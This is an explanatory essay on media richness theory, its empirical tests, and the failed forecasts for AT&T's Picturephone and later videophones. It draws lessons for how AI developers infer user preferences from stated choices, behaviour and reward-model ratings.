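# What the failure of media richness theory teaches about inferring user preferences for AI

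## What did media richness theory claim, and what does it mean to infer a preference?

Media richness theory describes how people in organisations choose, and should choose, among ways of communicating such as meetings, telephone calls, letters and printed reports. The management researchers Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed it in the early 1980s, when few managers had email. They ranked media by how well they help people reach an understanding, and argued that managers should talk when the meaning of a matter is unclear and write when everyone already understands it. In *Electronic Mail as the Medium of Managerial Choice* (1994), Markus found that managers used email for messages that the theory reserved for talk, and texting later spread well beyond the office.

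Developers of AI assistants similarly have to infer what people want from what people say and do, and the two often disagree. For example, someone might tell a survey that she prefers to call about serious things, but then text about them instead. Whether media richness theory can teach anything about such cases depends first on what Daft and Lengel claimed, which was narrower than the version people tend to remember.

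### Richness and the ranking of media

Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, defined richness as the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval. The interval matters because two people may eventually clear up a disagreement by letter, but letters are still the leaner medium if a ten-minute conversation would have done it.

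Four properties make a medium rich. The first is feedback, which lets a speaker who sees a puzzled face try again at once. The second is the number of cues, including tone of voice, gesture and expression as well as words. The third is personal focus, which lets the sender fit the message to the person receiving it. The fourth is variety of language, an idea from earlier work by Daft and Wiginton. Ordinary speech can express a wider range of meanings than numbers can, but less exactly.

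Daft and Lengel ranked five kinds of media by these properties. The table shows their 1986 order, with reasons from their earlier report, *Information Richness* (1983).

| Rank | Medium | Feedback | Cues | Personal focus | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face-to-face talk | Immediate | Words, voice, face, body | Yes | Natural |
| 2 | Telephone | Fast | Words and voice | Yes | Natural |
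| 3 | Letters and memos to a named person | Slow | Words on the page | Yes | Natural |
| 4 | Bulletins and standard documents | Slow or none | Words on the page | No | Natural |
| 5 | Numeric reports | None | Figures on the page | No | Numbers |

A meeting is thus a rich medium and a computer printout a lean one. Lengel and Daft (1984), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Relationship Between Media Richness and Managerial Information*, asked 22 outside judges, all academics or managers, to rate media from 0 to 100, and their ratings matched this order. Face-to-face talk scored 100 and the telephone 85.9. Letters, notes and memos fell between 67.1 and 54.1, standard reports got 32.3, and fliers and bulletins came last at 16.6. But the judges had a written description of richness in front of them, so their agreement shows that the ranking follows sensibly from the definition, not that a telephone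 call actually changes understanding faster than a letter.

The idea that more cues bring people closer predates Daft and Lengel's work. In the 1970s John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie, who studied telecommunications in Britain, proposed social presence theory. They defined social presence as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" and the resulting salience of the relationship. Put simply, it is how strongly one feels that somebody is there. Media with more cues tend to give more of it, according to the TheorizeIt reference page *Social Presence Theory*. Both theories rank media in much the same order, with face-to-face talk at the top. But social presence concerns how close people feel, while richness concerns how well they understand each other, and a person could easily want one without the other.

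### Missing data and conflicting readings

In media richness theory, the right medium for a message depends on what makes the message hard to understand. Daft and Lengel distinguished two obstacles to understanding that earlier writers on organisations had mostly treated as one.

Uncertainty is a lack of data. The model case is the game of twenty questions, in which each yes or no raises the player's chance of naming the hidden object by an amount that can be calculated exactly. Once the player has the answer, further questions add nothing. If a shop keeps running out of a product and losing customers, the manager knows what to ask (who orders the product, how many, in which weeks), and the answers are in the sales records. A paper stock report will provide them and may even let the firm write a rule for reordering, so a meeting to go over the figures would add very little.

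Equivocality is ambiguity that more data will not settle, because people interpret the situation differently. Daft and Lengel's example is whether to buy another company, Corporation X. Would it fit, and would it bring what the buyers hope for? "No one knows; no data can say for sure." Suppose the finance director sees a cheap factory, the head of research sees a rival laboratory that will take her budget, and the sales director sees customers who dislike the brand. A longer report on Corporation X would give each of them more material for the view they already hold. Before they can answer the question, they have to argue until they agree on what it is.

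Daft and Lengel also state the distinction more formally, using a space in which each dimension is a variable that bears on the decision. Uncertainty means not knowing a variable's value, while equivocality means not knowing whether the variable belongs in the space at all. The shop manager knows which variables matter but not their values, whereas the directors have not agreed on which variables matter.

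They treated uncertainty and equivocality as independent, though they granted that the two are related in practice. Launching a new product may involve a good deal of both, in which case managers need studies as well as discussion. Equivocality also depends on who is communicating. A scientist who sends a routine technical result to another scientist can expect to be understood, but a lawyer may interpret the same page quite differently. Researchers therefore can't judge a message's equivocality from its words alone, which makes the theory harder to test than it looks.

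### What the theory predicted

Media richness theory predicted that the more equivocal a message was, the richer the medium managers would choose, and the better a rich medium would serve them. For routine messages the theory favoured lean media, which Daft and Lengel described as effective for standard data and messages that people already understand well.

Lengel and Daft never claimed that people always favour richer channels, or always should. They described how a rich medium can do harm. In a conversation about something simple, a facial expression may seem to contradict the words, and the listener starts to wonder about a meaning that was never there. A person who texts "running ten minutes late" therefore fits the theory. The theory is harder to defend when people choose lean media for equivocal messages, especially if they come to no harm by doing so. Counting people's texts can't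 test the theory without some idea of what is in them.

Lengel and Daft tested their own prediction in a 1984 study. They interviewed eleven managers in eight organisations and collected 220 examples of real communications, which they cut down to 60. A panel of 30 judges then rated each one for how much two people would have to change their perspectives to understand one another. Lengel and Daft called this translation and used it as a practical stand-in for difficulty of understanding. Finally, 95 managers at a large petrochemical company in Houston went through all 60 incidents and marked the medium they would prefer for each.

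Managers chose face-to-face talk 13.5% of the time when understanding was easy to reach and 84.1% of the time when it was hard. Their use of letters, notes and memos fell from 62.4% to 10.8%. The results were also unexpectedly asymmetric. Nearly everyone chose to meet in person for the hardest messages, but choices varied more for easier ones, and in the second-easiest group face-to-face talk and addressed documents tied at 40.5% each. Lengel and Daft explained this by arguing that a rich medium can replace a lean one, though less efficiently, but a lean medium cannot replace a rich one, a claim that email and texting would later challenge.

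The study has limits. All 95 managers came from one company, whose personnel manager drew up the sample, and they chose media for hypothetical messages.

Half the managers in the study imagined sending each message, and the other half imagined receiving it. Lengel and Daft expected receivers to prefer leaner media, because a receiver may want to avoid the bother of a conversation, resist the sender's influence, or have more time to reply. They expected introverts to prefer leaner media too. Both effects appeared but were tiny. On the 100-point scale, the average choice was 83.6 for senders and 81.1 for receivers, and 82.2 for extroverts and 81.5 for introverts.

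Still, the reasoning touches on three things that the ranking of media leaves out. The first is control over when to communicate, how to word a message and when to stop. The second is asynchrony, which means that the parties need not take part at the same moment. The third is social exposure, the extent to which others can judge a person's voice, face, hesitation or feelings. In the ranking, slow feedback can only make a medium leaner, but someone who wants an hour to think before answering may find that delay the best thing about the medium.

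### Advice and description

Work on media richness theory combines advice about which medium works best for which message with a description of which media managers choose. El-Shinnawy and Markus (1992), in *Media Richness Theory and New Electronic Communication Media*, summarized the theory as advice that people should match the medium to the task to communicate effectively. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Rethinking Media Richness*, argued that Daft and Lengel had never meant to explain how managers choose. They complained that most tests had nonetheless asked managers to pick media for hypothetical messages, which measures what people think will fit but not what happens when they use it.

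The complaint about the tests is fair. The history is less convincing, since the founders plainly made both claims. Lengel and Daft's first hypothesis in 1984 was about which media managers select. The 1983 report moves back and forth between the two. On the side of advice, it has the story of a fashion chain with 36 stores, whose chief executive toured the shops and held weekly breakfast meetings with his top executives. His successor cancelled the breakfasts and the tours and ran the company from printouts, and within two years a group of board members and vice-presidents had him out. (It's a good story, and it tests nothing, because a new chief executive can fail for all sorts of reasons.)

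For their descriptive claim, Daft and Lengel relied on the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who had observed top managers and found that they much preferred talk to mail and technical reports. Designers of computer systems attributed this preference to ignorance or stubbornness. Daft and Lengel argued instead that top managers deal mostly with equivocal problems, for which reports are too lean, and that their habits therefore showed "an intuitive understanding of how to learn about things".

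This argument infers what people need from how they behave, by assuming that they know what serves them. It may well be right about chief executives. But it depends mostly on that assumption, and the same behaviour has other possible explanations, for instance that talking is quicker or that a personal visit flatters people. Lengel and Daft knew this in 1984, when they listed time pressure, ease of access and the symbolic value of a medium among the things that might also affect the choice.

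The best early attempt to connect the two claims was a field study of middle- and upper-level managers. Daft, Lengel and Trevino (1987), in *Message equivocality, media selection, and manager performance*, again found that managers preferred rich media for ambiguous messages and leaner media for clear ones. High performers were also more sensitive to the match between message and medium than low performers were. One would expect this if matching works, but also if able managers have learned what a sensible answer looks like, or if experience improves both their performance and their choice of media. Performance also describes a manager's whole job, so it cannot show whether any particular message would have gone better by telephone.

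### Kinds of evidence about what people want

One example can illustrate the terms needed to sort out such evidence. Ana has decided not to go home for the holidays and has to call or text her brother to tell him. He might take the news as a snub, a sign of money trouble or a continuation of last year's quarrel. This makes the message equivocal, so according to media richness theory, she should call.

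A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, a setting or an instruction. When asked in October how she likes to give this sort of family news, Ana says she would rather call. The 95 managers in Houston also stated preferences. Statements like these are easy to collect and can cover situations that have not happened yet. But Ana may be describing the sister she would like to be, or imagining a call on a free evening when her brother is in a good mood.

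A revealed preference is what a person's choices, ratings or usage suggest they want, given assumptions about how they choose. When Ana texts her brother in December instead of calling, the simplest inference is that she preferred texting. That inference holds only if she had a real choice between the two, had a fair idea of how each would go, and picked the one she thought better. Perhaps her brother was at work and couldn't answer. Perhaps she dreaded the silence on the line after she told him, in which case the text shows a wish to avoid exposure more than a liking for texting. The phone records the same message either way. Economists are used to this difficulty, because what a choice reveals depends so much on what the observer assumes.

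An experienced outcome is how an option turned out for the person, measured after they used it. For Ana, this includes whether she felt relieved and whether she had to spend the next evening explaining herself. The outcome may depend on when it is measured, since a text that was a relief on Monday can seem like a mistake by New Year. It also covers only the option she took, so comparing texting with calling requires other people in similar positions who did call, or an experiment that assigns some people to call and others to text. Her outcome may also not reflect her brother's.

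Preference learning is the name for methods that estimate what people want from data such as comparisons, ratings or behaviour, so that developers can train an AI system on the estimate or adapt the system to it. Suppose an assistant on Ana's phone has seen her face ten choices of this kind and text in seven of them. A common approach gives each option a score and supposes that the chance of choosing an option grows with its lead over the other:

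P(text) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a is the score for texting and b the score for calling. Seven texts out of ten give a gap a − b of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The assistant can use this gap to guess what Ana will do next time and offer to open a text. But it can't tell from the gap why she texts, because the number would be the same whether she enjoyed writing, feared her brother's temper, or found that the calls tended to fail.

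Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score an AI system's responses, then use its scores to train the system. Suppose many people ask an assistant for help with news like Ana's. The developers show raters two responses, one that drafts a kind and tactful text and another that suggests calling and offers some notes for the conversation, and ask which is better. From thousands of such judgements, the reward model learns to predict which response a rater will favour. Training then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring responses more often. If raters tend to prefer the draft because it looks finished and spares them an awkward call, the assistant will come to write drafts, even though the raters never sent the message or heard the brother's reply.

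## How did the theory fare when researchers tested it?

Researchers can test media richness theory by asking people which medium they would choose for a message, recording which medium they use, or checking how the communication turns out. Most early researchers used the first method, as Dennis and Valacich complained. People's answers usually fitted the theory, with some exceptions, but managers' actual use of email fitted it less well. Experiments with pairs of people working through a task gave almost no support to the theory's central claim that a richer medium helps most when meaning is unclear.

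### Which medium people say they prefer

By the late 1980s, two studies of managers had supported the theory, Lengel and Daft's in Houston and the field study in *Message equivocality, media selection, and manager performance*. Neither could cover instant messaging or texting, which students later adopted in large numbers.

Guo and Turner (2005), in *Messaging Media Perceptions and Preferences*, asked 50 Australian undergraduates to rate five media on the properties that make a medium rich. On a seven-point scale, the students gave face-to-face talk 6.40, the telephone 4.86, instant messaging 4.13, email 3.55 and phone text messages (SMS) 2.59. This is roughly the order you would expect from the definition. Instant messaging ranks above email because replies come within seconds, and SMS ranks last because it is slow and limited to 160 characters.

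The students then ranked the five media for six group coursework activities, with five points for a first choice and one for a last. For persuading group members to support an idea, face-to-face talk averaged 4.94, so nearly everyone put it first. For scheduling a meeting in two weeks' time, face-to-face talk averaged only 2.68, and email led with 4.50. SMS came last for all six activities. Guo and Turner concluded that the results supported the theory, and on the whole the results do support it.

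The exception was instant messaging, which the students thought richer than email. They still preferred email overall, by 3.68 to 2.34, and Guo and Turner suggested that they were less used to instant messaging for anything but personal chat. The survey's measure of equivocality is also a problem. It was based on whether an activity was poorly defined, out of the ordinary or new to the student, and a first meeting with a lecturer might score high on all three even if both people see the situation the same way.

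Kuyath and Winter, in *Distance Education Communications*, surveyed 72 high-school and college students at a mathematics and science competition in the United States. The students rated how effective email, instant messaging and the telephone would be in three situations, from 0 (ineffective) to 4 (very effective).

| Situation | Intended equivocality | Email | Instant messaging | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
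| Fixing a time and place to meet on Saturday | Low | 2.21 | 2.53 | 2.83 |
| Getting some clarification on a maths problem | Medium | 2.04 | 2.78 | 3.07 |
| Getting detailed help with a complicated maths problem | High | 1.68 | 2.54 | 3.18 |

The telephone's lead over email grew from 0.62 to 1.50 as the situations got harder, as one would expect if richness matters more for harder messages. But the students rated the telephone best even for fixing a time on Saturday, where the theory favours a lean medium. Kuyath and Winter concluded that this contradicts the theory. Their verdict is a little harsh, since a call does settle the time, and they asked only how well each medium would work, not how much bother it would be. A more serious difficulty is that a complicated maths problem isn't equivocal in Daft and Lengel's sense, because the student and the helper agree on what the question is, even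 though the student can't solve it.

Not every survey of preferences favoured the theory. El-Shinnawy and Markus compared email with voice mail at an aerospace company whose staff had easy access to both. Voice mail carries tone of voice, so according to the theory it should be richer, and staff should prefer it for equivocal messages. Thirty-one regular users, from clerks to vice-presidents, rated their preference in a list of situations from 1 (strongly voice mail) to 5 (strongly email). They preferred email for seven situations that called for facts, figures or files, with an average of 4.05, as the theory predicted. But they also preferred email, with an average of 3.48, for seven equivocal situations taken from Daft and Lengel's own research.

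Only three of the seven equivocal situations behind the second average showed a clear preference for email. The other four fell close enough to the midpoint that chance could explain the difference. One of the three clear preferences was for explaining confusing changes in benefits to twenty subordinates, where email has the advantage of reaching them all with one message. Convenience does not easily explain the strongest preference, 4.35, which was for using email to tell a new and rather sensitive employee that she had mishandled a conflict in her group.

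In interviews, the staff said voice mail suited short messages, such as a request to call back. "If it's sticky and requires negotiation, I definitely go for email," one explained, because email left a record. Another thought a voice distorted the message, since it was harder to understand than text. According to media richness theory, the extra cues in a voice should make a message easier to understand.

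However, voice mail gives no immediate feedback, and neither does email, so the study can't show whether these people would rather email than talk. El-Shinnawy and Markus acknowledged that fast feedback might be the most important part of richness, in which case the theory would predict little about a choice between two media that both lack it. Their results are evidence against the narrower idea that adding a voice is enough to make a medium better for equivocal messages.

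### How managers used email

In her 1994 study, Markus looked at what managers thought of different media and how they used email. The managers perceived the media much as the theory ranks them, but they used email more than the theory predicted and in different ways. Effective senior managers used it heavily, even for equivocal tasks.

This is worse for the theory than misuse of email by junior staff alone would be, because Daft and Lengel had relied on the instincts of top managers, and the 1987 field study on those of high performers. If effective senior managers also handle equivocal matters by email, either their instincts are wrong or email can do more than its ranking suggests.

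Adams, Morris and Van Scotter (1998), in *Examining E-mail Use in the Context of Virtual Organizations*, found something similar among 178 US Air Force managers. A message's content, the situation, and what the choice of medium would symbolise all influenced their use of email, as expected. But higher-ranking managers were no more sensitive to the match between medium and message than lower-ranking ones. This weakens the idea that senior managers have learned over their careers which messages need a conversation, though it doesn't overturn the 1987 result, because rank isn't the same as performance.

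Use alone doesn't show that email did the job, though. A manager may email about a disputed budget all week and then settle it in a five-minute conversation in the corridor. *Task Analyzability, Use of New Media, and Effectiveness* tried to connect use with results, covering email, voice mail, videoconferencing and online databases in several organisations. It sorted tasks by analysability, which is roughly how far a known procedure would get the work done. If the theory is right, using a medium should go with better results when it fits the task and worse results when it doesn't. The findings were mixed and depended on the dataset and the method of analysis, but they gave modest support to the idea that the task affects how useful a medium is. They are the most favourable findings for the theory among the studies of real use.

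### Does a richer medium improve results?

Experiments can answer questions that surveys and records of use can't, because the experimenter decides who uses which medium. In *The Effect of Medium and Task on Dyadic Communication*, Kinney and Watson (1992) randomly assigned 234 students to work in pairs face to face, by telephone or by typing to each other on a split screen. Each pair did two tasks. One was to agree on answers to eight mathematical and verbal questions from a graduate admissions exam. The other, meant to be the equivocal task, was to divide charitable funds among six projects, which had no correct answer.

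Typing slowed both tasks, although the theory, as Kinney and Watson applied it, predicted that it would speed up the exam questions and slow down the charity decision. The exam questions took 28.5 minutes by text and 10.5 face to face, while the charity decision took 21.9 minutes by text and 7.0 face to face. Each task took close to three times as long by text, and the small difference between the two slowdowns could easily have been chance. Talking by telephone was about as fast as meeting. The medium made no reliable difference to how far the partners moved towards agreement or to how satisfied they were with the communication.

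These results support one part of the theory. The pairs who typed reached similar outcomes to those who talked but took far longer, so text is leaner than talk by Daft and Lengel's definition. The theory's claim about matching media to tasks failed, because using text did not especially hurt performance on the equivocal task.

Kinney and Watson acknowledged weaknesses in their design. The students found the exam questions harder than the charity decision, so the less equivocal task was also the more difficult one, and the effects of equivocality and difficulty may have masked each other. The partners were strangers who met once. People who have no choice of medium may also try harder to make it work than people who could talk in person instead. Kinney and Watson considered their results more an endorsement of communicating by computer than a refutation of the theory, and they still thought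 talking face to face was often better.

Dennis and Kinney (1998), in *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media*, ran a more direct test. They again used pairs, who communicated by computer text or video, but varied two components of richness, the number of cues and the speed of feedback. The participants noticed the differences in richness, but matching richness to the equivocality of the task did not improve the quality of decisions, the time they took, the partners' movement towards agreement or their satisfaction. Having fewer cues slowed decisions, but it slowed them more on the less equivocal task, the opposite of what the theory implies.

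Some experiments have found that people make better decisions, as well as faster ones, when they talk than when they type. *Information Sharing in Face-to-Face, Teleconferencing, and Electronic Chat Groups* found that groups that met or spoke by audio link made better decisions than groups that used electronic chat, in less time and with less mental effort. But the best medium for sharing information was the audio link, which the theory ranks below a meeting. The groups' task was also to share information, which in the theory's terms is closer to reducing uncertainty than to resolving equivocality. The result is a good reason to avoid chat for that sort of problem, but it is no evidence that chat's disadvantage grows as meaning becomes less clear.

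Dennis and Valacich counted five studies of the effects of media use by 1999 and judged that, overall, the results went against the theory. That is a small number, and the studies were mostly of short laboratory tasks. Directors deciding whether to buy Corporation X may argue for months, know one another well, and have to live with the result. Experiments with strangers don't come close to those conditions, so matching the medium to the task may still help in such cases, though the theory's supporters haven't shown that it does.

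### Is the theory better at describing what people say than what they do?

The theory broadly failed when researchers tested it, although the evidence is somewhat mixed. The best evidence comes from Markus, who compared how the same managers perceived and used different media. The managers agreed with the theory about which media were rich, but they used email in ways it couldn't explain.

The other comparisons are between studies that differ in much more than whether they recorded what people said or what they did. Guo and Turner asked students about coursework, while Adams and colleagues studied the Air Force. El-Shinnawy and Markus collected only stated preferences and found preferences the theory didn't predict. The experiments don't reveal preferences, because participants couldn't choose their medium. They measure outcomes, and the medium people choose may not be the one that works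 best.

Almost all the studies support the theory's ranking of media. People of all sorts recognise the ranking, and text was slow in laboratory experiments, which is consistent with it. Surveys of imagined choices support the claim that people match medium to message, but it looks shakier in studies of email at work. The claim that matching improves results has the least support. The surveys therefore make the theory look much better than the experiments do.

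Surveys might make media richness theory look more accurate than it is. Respondents can tell that a face-to-face meeting is the sensible answer for a delicate message, and choosing it on a questionnaire takes almost no effort. At work, they would have to find a half-hour when both people are free.

### Experience with a medium

If effective managers use email for equivocal messages, perhaps email isn't lean for them. The management researchers John Carlson and Robert Zmud developed this idea in the 1990s as channel expansion theory. They argued that a medium has no fixed richness, and that people find it richer as they gain experience with it, with the topic and with the other person. Two colleagues who have emailed each other for years may both know that "fine" from one of them means trouble, while a stranger would need to hear the tone of voice.

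Later surveys support the claim about perceptions, finding that people with more of these kinds of experience tend to rate a medium as richer. This evidence accumulated slowly. Timmerman and Madhavapeddi (2008), in *Perceptions of Organizational Media Richness*, noted that only two earlier studies had tested the theory, both of them on email, before extending the tests to other media. A single survey also can't show whether people find a medium rich because they have used it a lot, or have used it a lot because it suited them from the start.

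It is less clear that this explains which medium people use. Guo and Turner cited channel expansion theory to account for their students' preference for email over instant messaging, but their figures fit it badly. The students knew email better and preferred it, yet still judged instant messaging to be richer. Familiarity seems to have made email more attractive without making it seem richer. Markus's managers pose the same problem, since they used email for equivocal tasks while still seeing the media roughly as Daft and Lengel did. (Experience might have narrowed the gap between email and talk in their minds without changing the order, and then the theory could still be right.)

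Channel expansion offers even less support for the advice that people should match medium to message. Participants in Dennis and Kinney's experiment perceived some media as richer than others, and matching still didn't help, so it makes no difference whether richness lies in the medium or in the user's perception of it. Experience may well explain part of the extra time that text takes. Kinney and Watson gave their students one hour of training, and friends who have typed to each other every day for years would surely be quicker. But that would make text better for every kind of message, and would not show that equivocal messages need a richer medium.

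Channel expansion theory keeps the word "richness" and the idea of matching, but loses much of the original theory's usefulness for forecasting. With the original ranking, a researcher could predict how people would use a new medium by looking at its properties. If richness depends on the history of each pair of users, the researcher has to wait until they have used the medium and then ask them.

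### Norms and sponsors

In one version of the social influence account, developed by the communication researcher Janet Fulk and colleagues, co-workers affect how rich a medium seems to the user. If your supervisor and closest colleagues think email is good for complicated discussions, you will probably come to think so too. Surveys have found that people's views of email resemble those of the people they work with. But colleagues also share the same kind of work and email system, so they might reach similar opinions without influencing one another. Dennis and Valacich also pointed to research by Ronald Rice and colleagues, who concluded that social factors have only minor effects on how rich people think a medium is. This version also shares a weakness with channel expansion, because it explains changes in perception, and Markus had found unexpected use even where perceptions were quite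 ordinary.

Markus made the more radical proposal that social processes can directly shape how people use a medium, whatever they think of its richness. She named three such processes: sponsorship, socialisation and social control. Suppose a chief executive favours email and does most business through it. New managers learn to do the same, and anyone who leaves messages unanswered is soon criticised. A manager in that company may email about an equivocal matter while believing that a meeting would be richer. Both the choice and the belief may be right, since the email is what will get a response.

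Markus's account implies that companies with similar work may use the same medium in different ways. She thought this could happen even with the telephone, and was more likely with something as new as email. Such differences would be hard to explain with a task-based theory. But researchers can use norms to explain almost any pattern once it has appeared. Adams and colleagues, for instance, suggested that organisational context might explain their unexpected result, though they had not set out to test it. To test the role of norms properly, researchers would need to measure them first and then check whether they predict use better than the content of the messages does.

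Markus argued that simple modifications of media richness theory could not explain her findings, and her version of social influence replaces the theory's description of how managers choose a medium. The message can still have a role in her account, since content mattered to the Air Force managers, and Guo and Turner's students still wanted to do their persuading in person. But the fit between medium and message becomes one influence among several, and often not the strongest. This change does not support the theory's advice to match medium to message, because a norm can lead a whole company to handle equivocal matters by email whether or not the results are good.

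Norms also leave much of the choice of medium unexplained. They can explain why one firm emails more than another, but not why a sponsor favoured email in the first place. Teenagers also took up texting with their friends without any such sponsor.

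## What did surveys and forecasts miss about videophones and texting?

Researchers who studied email at work could watch people who already had it, but forecasters have to predict how people will use a medium before they have it. Telephone engineers made two such forecasts in the late twentieth century and got both badly wrong. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, spent heavily on a videophone that almost nobody rented. The European engineers who designed text messaging saw it largely as a way to page people and send them notices, but their customers used it to talk to friends.

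The two cases provide less evidence than they seem to that people say they want rich media and then choose lean ones. The videophone was also expensive, awkward, and useless to anyone whose friends lacked one, while texting came free with a telephone that people were buying anyway.

### The Picturephone

AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a screen about five inches across, tests the broad assumption that people will want more cues if they can have them. Its failure can't count as a failed prediction of media richness theory, because AT&T showed it to the public in 1964, nearly twenty years before Daft and Lengel ranked media by richness. The theory would also recommend video only for equivocal matters, and most telephone calls are routine.

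Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, held that assumption openly. In *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of its magazine, executive vice president Julius Molnar complained that letters go only one way and carry little beyond the literal meaning of the words. The telephone added tone of voice, and the Picturephone would add the face. Molnar predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before 2000. His colleague Irwin Dorros cited office behaviour, suggesting that anyone who wants a word with a neighbour at work will walk over instead of ringing. But a walk next door is free, and the visitor can see at once whether the colleague is busy, so the habit is weak evidence of what anyone would pay to see a face on a screen.

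Molnar had noticed that newcomers worried about how they would look to the other person. He attributed this to novelty, since regular users at Bell Labs and AT&T had stopped being self-conscious and come to value seeing smiles and dropped jaws. That may be true, but those users worked for the company that was about to sell the videophone.

At the 1964 World's Fair in New York, AT&T let visitors make Picturephone calls to a matching exhibit at Disneyland in California, and interviewed about 700 of them afterwards. Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research* quotes *The Idea Factory*, a history of Bell Labs, which reports that the company summarised the reaction as "generally favorable". A majority saw a need for a Picturephone in their business. According to *Our love affair with the videophone*, 45% saw a need for one at home. Among business customers, 29% said they would be interested even at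 $60 to $80 a month.

*Picturephone* (2010), a short history on a blog, instead reports that the same visitors disliked the bulky equipment, the unfriendly controls and the small picture. Both accounts could be true, since visitors might dislike the equipment and still like the idea. A company report would probably emphasize that they liked the idea.

Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials then forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Commercial service opened in Pittsburgh in 1970, and a year later the city had 33 sets. In March 1972, Molnar told department heads at Bell Labs that Pittsburgh had eight paying customers. Chicago had 46 customers with 166 sets, and another 128 sets on order, after a vigorous sales campaign and a 50% discount. AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationally in 1973.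 NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* says it had cost $500 million to develop.

### What the interviews left out

The fairgoers may have given their honest opinions, but they were judging something quite different from what AT&T later sold.

Price is the most obvious difference. PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* puts the monthly charge at $160, at least double what the business visitors had considered. Public booths in three cities charged $16 to $27 for three minutes in the mid-1960s and, according to PhoneArena, had about 70 users in their first six months.

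Chicago offers a rough check on this explanation. If the discount came off the $160 charge, firms there paid about $80, the top of the price range at which 29% of business visitors had expressed interest. Chicago took more sets than Pittsburgh, but it is a much bigger city, and 46 customers is far below 29% of its businesses. Price probably mattered, but cutting it to the level in the survey did not produce the demand that the survey suggested. It is easier to express interest in a machine than to sign a contract for it when few others own one.

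Later surveys gave better warning of weak demand when they mentioned price. In 1992 AT&T tried again with a colour videophone that worked on ordinary lines and cost about $1,500. In *The Videophone*, Ackerman, Chen and colleagues (1992) reported a poll by the market research firm Yankee Group in which 34% of Americans were interested in owning one but would not pay more than $225. In their own survey, 43% said they were likely or highly likely to use a videophone, but fewer than a fifth of that group, or less than 9% of the whole sample, would pay over $999, which was still well below AT&T's price.

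Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, was harsher and saw no evidence that surveys of potential users helped predict demand. Forecasts also underestimated demand. Utley mentions a study that AT&T commissioned in 1971, which concluded that there was no market for mobile phones "at any price". Elton makes a more useful point about the people who commission forecasts. A manager who wants money for a new service is unlikely to tell superiors that it has a 40% chance of success, even if the gamble is a good one. We should therefore expect most new services to fail at first and most forecasts to predict that they will succeed.

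AT&T's Picturephone trial tested a different service from the one it later sold. In 1969, AT&T put 41 Picturephones into Westinghouse offices in Pittsburgh and New York, and Bell Labs reported that the users were enthusiastic. Each user could call 40 colleagues, some of them hundreds of miles away. The service that went on sale in Pittsburgh the next year had no long-distance connection. A manager could see someone across town, whom she could easily visit, but not someone in New York. Bell Labs had expected its first customers to be companies with scattered offices, and long-distance calling was the feature those companies most needed.

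### Why an unpopular network may still be one that people want

A communication service is worth more to each user when more people have it. Economists call this a network effect, and it makes sales an unreliable guide to what people want. Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Labs, worked out the consequences in 1974, with a video service as his main example. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) explains the simplest version of his model.

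Let f be the fraction of the population that subscribes, and let w be what the service would be worth to a given person if everybody had it. With only a fraction f on the network, the service is worth f × w to her, so she subscribes at price p if

f × w ≥ p

Now suppose that w varies evenly across the population from 0 to 1. The fraction of people who want to subscribe is then 1 − p/f. The network stays the same size when that fraction equals f, which happens at

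f = (1 ± √(1 − 4p)) / 2

At a price of 0.16, the two solutions are 0.2 and 0.8. If fewer than 20% of people subscribe, some of them will find the service not worth the price and leave, which makes it worth less to the rest, until nobody is left. Once the network passes 20%, it grows by itself to 80%. Tastes and price are the same in both cases, but an observer who looked only at sales would report that the public had no interest in video in the first case and that video was a great success in the second.

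The model may also explain why sales were dismal even if the fairgoers were sincere. A visitor who says she would like a Picturephone at home is presumably imagining that her sister has one too, so her answer is about w. But when she decided whether to get one in 1970, her sister had no set. That decision depended on f × w, and f was almost zero.

Network effects can't be the whole explanation, though. Rohlfs himself thought it unrealistic to treat everyone as equally worth calling, because most people talk mainly to a few others. A small group can form its own network. The Los Angeles Times' *Finally, the Videophone* (1993) describes Jerry Ganz, a retired investor who bought one of AT&T's new videophones and then seven more for his children and grandchildren. Other buyers mostly bought in pairs, and total sales were an estimated 4,000 in six months. If ordinary families had placed great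 value on seeing one another, more of them might have done as Ganz did, at least on a smaller scale. But each set cost over $1,000, so few families could afford to try them.

Some people disliked the idea for other reasons. In the Los Angeles Times' *Service Costly, Transmitted Image Far From Perfect*, an AT&T spokesman recalled customers who would hate to have a Picturephone around when they stepped out of the shower. He said companies had wondered how much they needed to see the other person to get their point across. A. Michael Noll, a communications professor who had earlier done market research for AT&T, argued that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the failure. When he asked lecture audiences who would like to see the person at the other end of a call, some raised their hands, but very few did when he asked who would like to be seen. A number of people said they would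 pay extra not to have the service.

A show of hands is poor evidence, especially when the speaker has already made up his mind. *Our love affair with the videophone* cites a 2004 paper by Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs that does list cost among the causes of the videophone's failure, along with a weak economy and the lack of other users. Still, Noll's two questions can reveal a difference that a single question about interest would miss. If most people want to see the other caller but few want to be seen, a service that always shows both may disappoint people who said they were keen.

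### Gordon Bell's bet

By the 1990s videophone equipment was becoming cheap. In June 1996 the computer engineer Gordon Bell bet his colleague Jim Gray that video calling would soon be routine. According to *The Lack of PC-based Video-Telephony* (Bell, 2002), the bet was that by April 2001 half of all new PCs running a Microsoft operating system would come with a videophone, and at least a fifth of those machines would be used for a video call daily or five times a week. The loser would publish a paper online explaining why he lost.

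In his paper, Bell admits to "wishful thinking". He had seen $20 cameras, college students keeping in touch over an early video program, and a boom in internet companies, and assumed that widespread use would follow. Cameras became common add-ons, but regular video calling remained uncommon.

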